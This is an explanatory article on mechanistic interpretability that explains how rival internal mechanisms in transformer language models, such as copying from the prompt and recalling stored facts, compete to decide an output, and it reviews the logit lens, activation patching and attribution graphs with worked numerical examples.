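# Model failures as competition between internal mechanisms

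## What it means for one internal mechanism to outcompete another

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It can contain a mechanism that favours the right answer and still get the answer wrong, because another mechanism, active on the same input, favours something else and has more influence on the output. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge or skill that the right answer needs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have proposed this kind of explanation for errors in factual recall, arithmetic, code and multi-step reasoning. Most of their evidence comes from open models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are much smaller than the commercial systems that most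 people use.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts of this form:

> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

Two continuations make sense. "Apple" is true, and a model can learn it from its training text. "Google" is what followed the same four words one sentence earlier. A model that can recall facts and can also repeat text has a route to each answer, and both routes operate on the same input. Ortu and colleagues call this a competition of mechanisms, and they ask how one of the two comes to dominate the final prediction. (In GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, repetition wins about 96% of the time.)

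### How a transformer adds up an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

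Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It gives each earlier token a weight, reads mostly from the tokens with large weights, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time, adding a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Heads and neurons are the *components* whose contributions researchers usually measure. GPT-2 small has 144 heads across twelve layers.

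The idea of competition becomes precise through a property that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put at the centre of their analysis. Each component adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that after layer *l* the vector is

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads and mˡ that of its neurons. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the scores. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the score of any token *t* is itself a sum, with one term for each component and one for the original input token:

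score(t) = c₀(t) + c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + cₙ(t)

Anyone with access to the model can therefore compute how much a given head contributed to "Apple". Before the final multiplication, however, the model normalizes the vector, which roughly amounts to dividing every contribution by a common factor. This factor doesn't change which of two tokens ranks higher, but it differs between prompts. As Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up The Facts*, a head's measured contribution can therefore vary a little from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the head.

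A *mechanism*, or pathway, is a set of components that together push the output towards a particular answer for an identifiable reason. One of the best understood relies on the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that came after it. The iPhone prompt ends with "by", and "Google" came after the earlier "by", so an induction head raises the score of "Google". It doesn't use information about phones to do this, and such heads work even on random strings of tokens, provided that the string repeats.

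Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its contribution with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and seeing how the answer changes. Because a single head or neuron may take part in several unrelated tasks, much recent work instead describes mechanisms by their *features*, directions in the space of activations that respond to an identifiable concept, such as a familiar name. *Circuit Tracing* describes one method, which replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, then follows the computation step by step. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 framework, revisited it in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

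### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has one right answer and one serious rival, and that eleven components affect their scores. One is a sound head, meaning it reliably tracks the right answer on inputs of this sort. It adds 3.0 to the right token but also 1.0 to the rival, because it isn't perfectly selective. The other ten components are weak. Each adds 0.1 to the right token and 0.4 to the rival, so together they add 1.0 and 4.0. Each cell in the table below lists the right token's number first.

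| | Sound head adds | Ten weak components add | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 27% / 73% |
| Sound head × 1.6 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 55% / 45% |
| Sound head contributes nothing | 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 5% / 95% |

The sound head favours the right token by 2.0 points. No weak component favours the rival by more than 0.3, but together they favour it by 3.0, so the rival wins. Multiplying the sound head's output by a factor α changes the right token's lead to 2.0α − 3.0, which is positive once α exceeds 1.5. At α = 1.6, the right token wins with a probability of about 55%. The model already had the information that picks out the right answer, but its effect on the output was too weak. This is a *competition* in the strict sense, because two or more mechanisms active on the same input favour different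 answers and their relative strength decides the output.

If the sound head instead contributes zero, the right token loses 1.0 to 4.0, and multiplying the head's output by 1.6 or any other factor still gives zero. Turning down the ten weak components only shrinks the rival's lead towards a tie. Multiplying them by a negative factor would make the right token win on this prompt, but it would push the model towards the wrong answer on every prompt where those components favor the right one. This failure is a *missing ability*, meaning that no component computes or stores what the right answer needs, so rebalancing the components cannot supply it.

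The example has a fairly close counterpart in real models. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) had seven models close nested parentheses in a line of code, ranked the models' components by reliability, and multiplied the output of the most reliable ones by factors between 1.1 and 2.0. On lines that need three or four closing parentheses, scaling up the output of ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to nearly 100%. In a real model, however, later components read a head's output, so changing it may change their outputs too. A table of fixed contributions cannot show this effect.

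### Summed scores, suppression and gating

Researchers use the word "competition" for at least three different arrangements. The worked example shows competition by *summed scores*, in which each mechanism contributes to the scores independently and the sum at the output determines the result.

Chughtai and colleagues describe that arithmetic in detail, although most of what they describe is cooperation. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads attend to the relation and promote countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. Most of these heads could not do the task alone, but their summed output is highest for Italy because both groups promote it. The same addition can also work against the right answer. In Pythia-2.8b, the open model they mainly studied, certain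 subject heads extract the same attribute whatever the question is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still adds substantially to the score for "basketball". The researchers kept only prompts on which the right answer ranked in the model's top ten, usually first, so these heads are mostly outweighed in their data but may not be on other prompts.

In *suppression*, one component directly lowers the score of its rival's answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small does this. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". In response, the head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the token's score, which makes "war" more likely. By the paper's measure, this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The head does the same in the iPhone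 prompt, where Ortu and colleagues found that it helps "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google".

A suppressing head's contribution depends on what there is to suppress. McDougall and colleagues took sentences that name two people, John and Mary, and stop just before saying whom Mary gave something to, so that the next word should be "John". They then ablated the three heads that do most to copy "John" to the output. Later components made up for part of the loss. Two heads that had been suppressing "John" accounted for 39% of that compensation, because without the copying heads they had much less to suppress. Simply subtracting the three copying heads' original contributions would therefore have overestimated the effect of ablating them.

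In *gating*, which happens earlier in the computation, one signal controls whether another mechanism runs at all. The best-known case is in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a pathway for declining to answer is active by default, and that features for known names switch it off. They suspect that many invented answers occur because these features switch the pathway off when they should not.

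Gating also makes the test at the end of the worked example unreliable. A sound mechanism that a gate has switched off adds zero to the final scores, and multiplying its contribution by 1.6 still gives zero. At the output, this looks the same as a missing ability, but the ability is present, and intervening on the gate would reveal it.

### The task decides which mechanism is right

Whether "Google" is an error depends on the task, not on anything inside the model. When the prompt starts with "Redefine", it arguably calls for "Google", and Ortu and colleagues treat "Apple" as the mistaken answer when they discuss what confuses the model. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count a rise in answers like "Apple" as an improvement in factual recall, which is also fair because that is a different task.

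Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reran these experiments and tried other opening words. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 3.4% of prompts that put "Fact Check" before a false sentence, against 5.0% with "Redefine". The model does much the same thing in both cases, but copying the false sentence is a failure after "Fact Check", since the user presumably wants the truth. Dotsinski and colleagues had expected a result like this. They hypothesized that the model does not treat "Redefine" as an instruction and simply finishes a sentence it has already seen once. Whether a mechanism is "sound" or "faulty" therefore depends on the task, and the same copying would be correct if a user wanted a passage quoted exactly.

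### The case for a missing ability

There are two rival hypotheses for any particular error. On the *lost competition* hypothesis, a mechanism that favours the right answer is active on the input the model gets wrong, and it would win if the balance of strengths were different. On the *missing ability* hypothesis, nothing in the model computes or stores what the answer needs. Missing ability is quite plausible at the outset, and work on competition sometimes moves past it rather quickly. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), which examines multi-step reasoning errors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and other models, infers from the models' uncertainty at the tokens where errors occur that "there must exist correct and erroneous reasoning trajectories" inside them. This does not follow, because a model that lacked the ability would be uncertain too. The paper also compares attention heads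 on correct and erroneous predictions, and its case for competition has to rest on that comparison.

Absent knowledge is the simplest alternative. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only prompts whose fact the model could complete unaided. When Dotsinski and colleagues checked, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000. On the remaining prompts, a win for the copied word may mean little more than that the fact was never firmly in the model. (It may also have ranked a close second, so the count does not establish absence. The main findings survived once they had filtered the prompts properly.)

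A failure can also come from poor representation, as in an example Elhage and colleagues describe in one-layer models. An attention head in these models determines where to read from and what to promote in two separate steps. If it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head produces this error by itself, and turning it up would strengthen the right and wrong continuations together.

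Diffuse noise is the hardest alternative to tell from competition. The ten weak components form a mechanism, and the sound head has lost a competition, if they all favour the rival for one identifiable reason, such as copying from the prompt. If they do so through ten unrelated accidents, the model has one mechanism and a lot of noise, but every number in the table stays the same. Rai and colleagues write of faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, but some of their results fit the noise explanation at least as well. Most of the components they measured promoted right and wrong tokens alike, and hardly any promoted a token only when it was correct. Turning up the sound head would work under either explanation. Its success across inputs with different right answers is good evidence that the model doesn't lack the ability, but weak evidence about whether the opposing components form a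 mechanism.

Amplifying the heads sometimes does not work. Multiplying the output of thirty heads left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction, while the same change raised Pythia-6.9b from 14% to 35% on multiplication. GPT-2 small never improved much on lines that need four closing parentheses, but GPT-2 Medium, which has the same number of heads that get this case right, reached nearly 100%. Rai and colleagues found that differences in how noisy the two models' heads are did not explain the gap, and they leave the failure unexplained. The model could lack the ability, but a closed gate or a poor choice of heads would also produce this result. Their method also assumes that contributions simply add up, and they acknowledge that it may overlook mechanisms that work by suppressing noise.

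## Tracing two rival answers through a model's layers

Every token's score is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so anyone who wants to know why "Google" beat "Apple" can subtract one sum from the other. The result is the *logit difference*, the score of the right answer minus the score of its rival:

LD = score(right) − score(rival)

The logit difference is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, so it is positive when the right answer ranks higher. Each component makes its own contribution to this difference, which is zero if the component raises both scores equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that promotes every first name. In a sentence about John and Mary, such a head raises the scores of both names without affecting which one ranks higher.

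Probability is the obvious alternative measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ. A component can add a fixed amount to a score, but the effect on the probability depends on everything else the model has added. By their account, adding two points to a score can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

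Some rival answers don't fit into a single token. For example, a sentence containing an idiom can continue in many ways that fit the figurative reading and many that fit the literal one. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) adds up the probabilities of a set of continuations for each reading and keeps the two totals separate. This makes it possible to tell whether an intervention raises one total or lowers the other, which the difference between them would not show.

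### Reading the scores at each layer

The *logit lens* is the simplest way to follow two answers through a model. It takes the residual stream after some layer *l*, normalizes it, and multiplies it by the model's final output matrix W:

LogitLens(xˡ) = norm(xˡ) · W

This is like stopping the model early, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this after every layer gives two curves, one for each answer.

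Ortu and colleagues drew these curves for their iPhone prompts in GPT-2 small. At the last position, where the model makes its prediction, both scores climb from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. "Google" pulls ahead after the fifth layer, and its lead keeps growing. At the second mention of the subject (here "iPhone"), the first MLP layer raises the average score of the true answer from 0.9 to 1.93. In the early layers, the false answer is most readable at its own position in the first sentence. The model therefore contains both pieces of information before the curves separate at the last position, and attention heads later move them to that position.

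Readings from early layers may be unreliable. The final matrix fits the vectors that the last layer produces, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. Later layers also tend to add a vector whose average isn't zero, so skipping them gives the matrix an input unlike those it normally receives. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other families of models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network. Its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only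 0.0068 bits.

This bias matters when comparing rival answers. If the lens favours "Google" over "Apple" at layer 5 whatever the prompt, the curves will show an early lead that no mechanism produced. One check is to swap the roles of the two words, using prompts that attribute a Google product to Apple, and see whether the lead moves to "Apple".

Belrose and colleagues' own remedy, the *tuned lens*, learns a correction for each layer before applying the final matrix:

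TunedLens(xˡ) = LogitLens(Aˡxˡ + bˡ)

The matrix Aˡ converts the layer's representation into the form the last layer uses, and the vector bˡ stands in for what later layers add on average. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts both until the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the true next word, training does not push the lens to predict the next word better than the model does. The lens had much less bias than the logit lens and gave usable readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

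They also tested whether the lens relies on information the model uses. In one layer of Pythia-410M, they erased the directions that most influenced the lens and measured how much the model's output changed. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens but barely affected the model.

Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment on prompts whose worked examples carry wrong labels. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the readings peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. A right answer that is readable in an early layer but not in the last is about as suggestive of a lost competition as an observation can be. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so a high reading for "Apple" at some layer may mean that the model's state there usually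 precedes "Apple", even though no component has yet promoted the word.

### Splitting the final difference among components

*Direct logit attribution* applies the output matrix to each component's own contribution, instead of to the whole stream. The logit difference then breaks up into shares:

LD = Σ [cᵢ(right) − cᵢ(rival)]

Here cᵢ(right) is what component *i* adds to the right answer's score, and cᵢ(rival) is what it adds to the rival's. Ortu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order ("Google" minus "Apple"), so a positive share in their results favours copying.

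Attention mattered more than the MLPs, and layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing. Most of the contribution came from a few heads. Two heads in layer 7 supplied 75% of that layer's push towards the copied word, and two in layer 9 supplied 65% of that layer's push. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 supplied 33% and 37% of the whole network's contribution towards the true answer.

Of those last two heads, head 7 in layer 10 is the suppressing head described earlier, and head 10 in layer 11 works the same way. They lower the false word's score (by 1.13 and 1.05) without promoting the true one. They look like heads that recall the fact because a logit difference gives the same credit for lowering one answer's score as for raising the other's, so it is worth checking the two scores separately. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to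 0.65%, which confirms that the heads matter.

This kind of attribution counts only a component's *direct* effect on the output. The MLP that makes "Apple" readable at the word "iPhone" writes at a position that can't directly affect the prediction, so its attribution is zero, even if a later head depends on its output. Early layers may therefore be indispensable even though they contribute almost nothing to the final difference by this measure.

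### Where answers separate and where the cause lies

The layer where two curves diverge is easy to over-interpret, because the cause may lie many layers earlier. Suppose an early MLP retrieves a fact at the subject's position, and a head twenty layers later copies it to the last position. The lens shows no sign of the fact at the last position until that head acts. If the MLP failed to retrieve the fact, the failure would also first appear at that head's layer, twenty layers after its cause. A similar gap appears in work on a model that ranks 9.11 above 9.8, where the answers visibly diverge at layer 25 but the patch that corrects them acts at layer 10.

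Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, use both observation and intervention. They further trained GPT-2 XL and three other models on invented biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same data without the contradicting versions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the logit lens showed both copies growing more certain together until layer 40. From there, the copy trained without contradictions kept converging on its answer, while the other became less certain.

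Pham and colleagues suggest that the model settles on an answer early and that the conflicting knowledge appears only in the final layers. The curves alone can't establish this, since both universities could be present earlier in a form that the lens doesn't detect, or at the position of the person's name. To test for a causal effect, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a run that gives the other answer. In GPT-2 XL, the most effective replacement, at layer 43, changed the answer in only 23.5% of cases, so no single layer's attention output controls the outcome in that model. In the other three models, the best layer changed 63% to 73% of answers and was also near the end. But the replacements affected only the last position, so the experiment doesn't show what happened earlier at the person's name.

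### Building a pair of prompts

Replacing an activation in this way is called *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and records the normal output. In a third run, the researcher repeats the second prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved value from the first run. Any change in the output must come from replacing that activation.

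Patching can only find components that treat the two prompts differently, so what it finds depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the second prompt is the same phrase in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that process the landmark. Patching misses any component that responds to both prompts in the same way, such as one that only registers that a place name should follow.

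The same reasoning applies to a competition. Starting from "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a researcher could change one thing at a time:

| Change to the prompt | What patching can locate | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| The first sentence says "Apple" | Components that carry or copy the word from the first sentence | Both mechanisms now favour "Apple", so the pair reveals little about recall |
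| "Windows" replaces "iPhone" in both sentences | Components that recall who developed the product | "Google" may win both times, so the scores to compare are those of "Apple" and "Microsoft" |
| "Fact Check" replaces "Redefine" | Components that respond to the instruction | GPT-2 small behaves almost identically on the two, so there is little difference to trace |

The swapped words should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, positions in the two runs don't line up, and the patch copies an activation to the wrong place.

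Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected only one of the three. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three. A search may therefore miss a head because of the prompts chosen, even when the model uses that head.

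Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of exchanging words, so they don't have to find a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise against using noise when words can be exchanged. On normal prompts, the three copying heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After words were exchanged, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. After noise was added, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the whole logit difference after an exchange, but only about half of it after noise.

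For naturally occurring errors, a well-matched pair of runs may not exist. Pham and colleagues needed a run in which the model recalled one university without conflict, but the person had two. Using someone else who attended the same university introduces the other differences between the two people. The researchers therefore also patched in activations from the clean copy of the model running the same prompt, a method called cross-model activation patching. On the invented biographies, it worked about as well as ordinary patching, changing 21.4% of GPT-2 XL's answers at the best layer. On conflicts about real facts, it changed 14.1%, and it was also less effective on real facts than on invented ones in the other three models.

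A carefully built pair still has one answer on each side, and the comparison itself may encourage an explanation with two mechanisms.

### Patching in both directions

Suppose that one prompt of a pair produces the right answer and the other produces the rival. Patching from the correct run into the failing run tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to bring back the right answer. The usual measure is a restoration score, with each term a logit difference:

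restoration = (patched − failing) / (correct − failing)

Zero means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. The table below shows three invented patches. The correct run has a logit difference of +3 and the failing run has −1, so the gap is 4.

| Run | Right answer's score | Rival's score | Logit difference | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 12 | +3 | 1 |
| Failing | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0 |
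| Patch A | 15 | 13 | +2 | 0.75 |
| Patch B | 12 | 10 | +2 | 0.75 |
| Patch C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

Patch A restores (2 − (−1)) / 4 = 0.75 of the gap by raising the right answer's score. Patch B restores the same fraction by lowering the rival's score, which points to a different mechanism. Patch C lowers both scores sharply. If the scores for the rest of the vocabulary haven't fallen too, the patch has just damaged the model, even though it restores 0.25 of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case. Because the failing run starts with a strong preference for the rival, anything that makes the model more indecisive appears to restore part of the gap.

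The score also doesn't measure accuracy. In this example, the right answer overtakes the rival when the logit difference passes zero, at a restoration of 0.25. A patch that scores 0.26 therefore changes the answer while one that scores 0.24 doesn't, though the two are almost equally important. If the correct and failing runs differ very little, the denominator is close to zero and the score is almost meaningless.

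The reverse experiment copies an activation from the failing run into the correct one. It tests whether the activation it replaces was *necessary*. The corresponding measure is the fraction of the gap that the patch removes, (correct − patched) / (correct − failing). If the patched run has a logit difference of 2.6, the patch has removed (3 − 2.6) / 4, or 0.1, of the gap.

If components add to the scores without affecting one another, the two experiments must agree. Let *d* be a component's contribution to the logit difference in the correct run minus its contribution in the failing run. Patching the component into the failing run adds *d*, and the reverse patch subtracts *d*, so both measures equal *d* divided by the gap between the two runs' logit differences. If a component restores 0.75 in one direction but destroys only 0.1 in the other, something else in the model must be interacting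 with it.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such interactions. In one, either of two components is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one of them in the failing run recovers that answer, but breaking one in the correct run changes nothing, because the other takes over. Real models contain backup heads that behave roughly like this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the original head's contribution, so removing the head revealed less than a third of what it contributed.

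In the other interaction, the answer needs both components. Their invented example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the other prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head alone leaves the output unchanged because "Peace" is still missing. The reverse patch shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is encoded elsewhere, but in the Nobel example the head carries relevant information even though restoring it alone has no effect.

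Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because an activation copied from a correct run carries the results of all the earlier computation in that run. In the Nobel example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its activation in the correct run already reflected both words. Similarly, patching a late head may bring in "Apple" and recover the answer even if nothing in the failing run favoured "Apple". A high restoration score therefore shows where the deciding information passes through the model, but not that the failing run had that information. The evidence that it did is stronger when the patched activation is only a gating signal that doesn't specify the answer, since the answer must then come from the failing run itself.

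The choice between probability and logit difference matters again here, especially for suppression. In Zhang and Nanda's failing runs, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so a head that suppresses it could lower that probability by at most three percentage points. Head 10 in layer 11 lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below their detection threshold. They did detect the head when they used logit difference. It is one of the two heads that Ortu and colleagues found suppressing "Google", so a search based on probability could miss almost all of one side of the competition.

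Some studies patch several neighbouring layers together, which tends to make the effect look stronger. Zhang and Nanda compared joint patches of GPT-2 XL's MLPs with the sum of the same patches made one layer at a time. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint patch's peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum's. The layers may really cooperate, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole window's peak to its middle layer.

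An ordinary patch also changes everything downstream of the patched component. *Path patching* restricts the change to one chosen receiver. Suppose component A promotes an answer and component B takes A's output as input. A might affect the answer only through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B amplifies or cancels the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish these arrangements, unlike ordinary patching. A researcher who suspects suppression needs to know which arrangement is present.

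### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching one component takes one run of the model. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and testing every one at every position of a prompt is expensive even in a model of that size. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend fast approximations for large models, and the best known is *attribution patching*. It estimates all the patches at once from the gradient of the logit difference, which measures how fast the difference would change if each activation moved slightly:

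estimated effect = (activation in correct run − activation in failing run) × gradient in failing run

If an activation is 2 in the correct run and 0.5 in the failing run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6 points. Computing the numbers for every component takes two forward runs and one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from one activation to the other. Attention often violates this. For example, a head might choose between two tokens and add 4 points to the logit difference when it attends fully to the first. Its attention weight on that token is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* is the first token's attention score minus the second's. If *z* is −6 in the failing run and +2 in the correct run, patching *z* raises the weight from about 0.002 to 0.88 and adds about 3.5 points. But the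 gradient of the logit difference at *z* = −6 is only about 0.01, so the estimate for this change of 8 in *z* is about 0.08 points.

The approximation is therefore least accurate when a signal has almost completely switched a pathway off, which is one of the arrangements that researchers studying competition most want to find. In this example, using the gradient from the correct run would give about 3.4, which is much closer to the true value. A small estimate doesn't rule out a component, and a large disagreement between the two estimates is a good reason to run the real patch.

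### Graphs of whole pathways

Patching identifies which components matter but not how they fit together. Attribution graphs are meant to show those connections directly. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the model's MLPs with features, each of which reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the prompt under study, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they fix the attention weights and normalization at the values the original model computed. Every direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.

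The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the correction terms and the candidate output tokens. Each connection has the weight

weight(s → t) = activation of s × strength of the linear paths from s to t

and the weights arriving at a feature add up to its total input. A feature with an activation of 2 and a path strength of 0.5 to another feature therefore supplies 1 unit of that feature's input. The arithmetic is the same as in direct logit attribution, except that it applies at every step and not only at the output. In principle, a researcher can follow one chain back from "Apple" and another from "Google" and see where they meet.

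Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes it to the parts that most influence the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The removed nodes may include the losing answer's pathway, particularly if that answer has a low probability and isn't among the outputs that the graph tracks.

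Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The graph shows one route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and a shortcut that skips Texas. Both routes lead to the right answer, so they don't compete here. The researchers then tested the graph on the real model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

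The swap is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, and patching single layers would probably not have revealed it as clearly. Not every intervention on a graph tests it this independently. In these experiments the researchers held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects before that layer match the graph's direct effects by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

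The corrections make the graph's numbers match the original model exactly on the prompt being studied, but they don't guarantee that the features work like the neurons they replace. Without the corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are drawn from those successes.

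For work on rival answers, the most serious gap is attention. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph shows what a head moves from one position to another but not why it attended there. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a model abbreviating "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" barely registers in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it works mainly by directing attention. The effects of induction heads and suppressing heads depend on where they attend, so a graph of the iPhone prompt could show those effects without explaining what triggered them.

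Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the May 2025 release of *circuit-tracer*, software for applying the method to openly available models. Users can also set a feature to any value and observe the output, so they can test a graph on the model it came from.

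## Memorized facts against evidence in the prompt

Much of the research on competing mechanisms uses prompts that contradict the model's *parametric memory*, the facts and text stored in its weights during training. Which one the model should follow depends on the situation. It should drop an outdated fact when a user pastes in this morning's news, but keep a true one when someone has planted a false claim in a web page. Following an earlier survey, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) separates this kind of conflict from contradictions between two passages in the prompt and between two memorized facts.

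### Capitals and training frequency

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that first state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask what the capital of Poland is. "Warsaw" counts as the memorized answer and "London" as the in-context answer. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave them 62,992 prompts. They worked mainly with the Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents.

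The more often a country appears in that text, the more often the models gave its real capital, as expected if frequent facts leave a stronger trace in the weights. The frequency of the contradicting city also mattered, which is harder to explain. A prompt that names Beijing as Poland's capital overrides the memorized answer less often than one that names Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Induction heads can copy random tokens, so a pure copying mechanism should copy both cities equally well. Perhaps a famous city has associations that work against the false statement, such as Beijing's with China, but the frequency counts alone can't confirm this.

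Yu and colleagues tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that larger models gave the memorized answer more often. This increase appeared first for the most frequent countries, then for rarer ones as the models grew.

### One head that changes most answers

To find the components responsible, Yu and colleagues then computed how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b contributes to the score of "London" minus the score of "Warsaw", using 200 sample prompts. From the heads that consistently favoured one answer, they picked a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19, and multiplied each head's output by a range of factors.

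The most effective change was to multiply the memory head by a negative number. Across all the prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (the paper's abstract gives 88%), and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. The effect of training frequency also disappeared. Turning the memory head up had a much smaller effect, raising memorized answers only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because much of fact recall happens in MLPs, which this experiment did not change.

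Multiplying a head's output by a negative factor reverses its effect rather than just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 points to the lead of "Warsaw", multiplying its output by −0.7, the best value in the tuning runs, makes it subtract 1.4 points, a total change of 3.4. The experiment therefore shows that this head's output can control the answer, but not that the model would have answered "London" if the head had contributed nothing. Setting the head's output to zero would test more directly whether it was suppressing the in-context answer.

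The intervention also changed the form of the answers. Before it, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those named the in-context city. Once a model has started to repeat a sentence from its prompt, an induction head can finish it. The memory head may therefore have affected how the answer began, and that beginning may have led to the choice of city. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down encourages copying, but say this needs more experiments.

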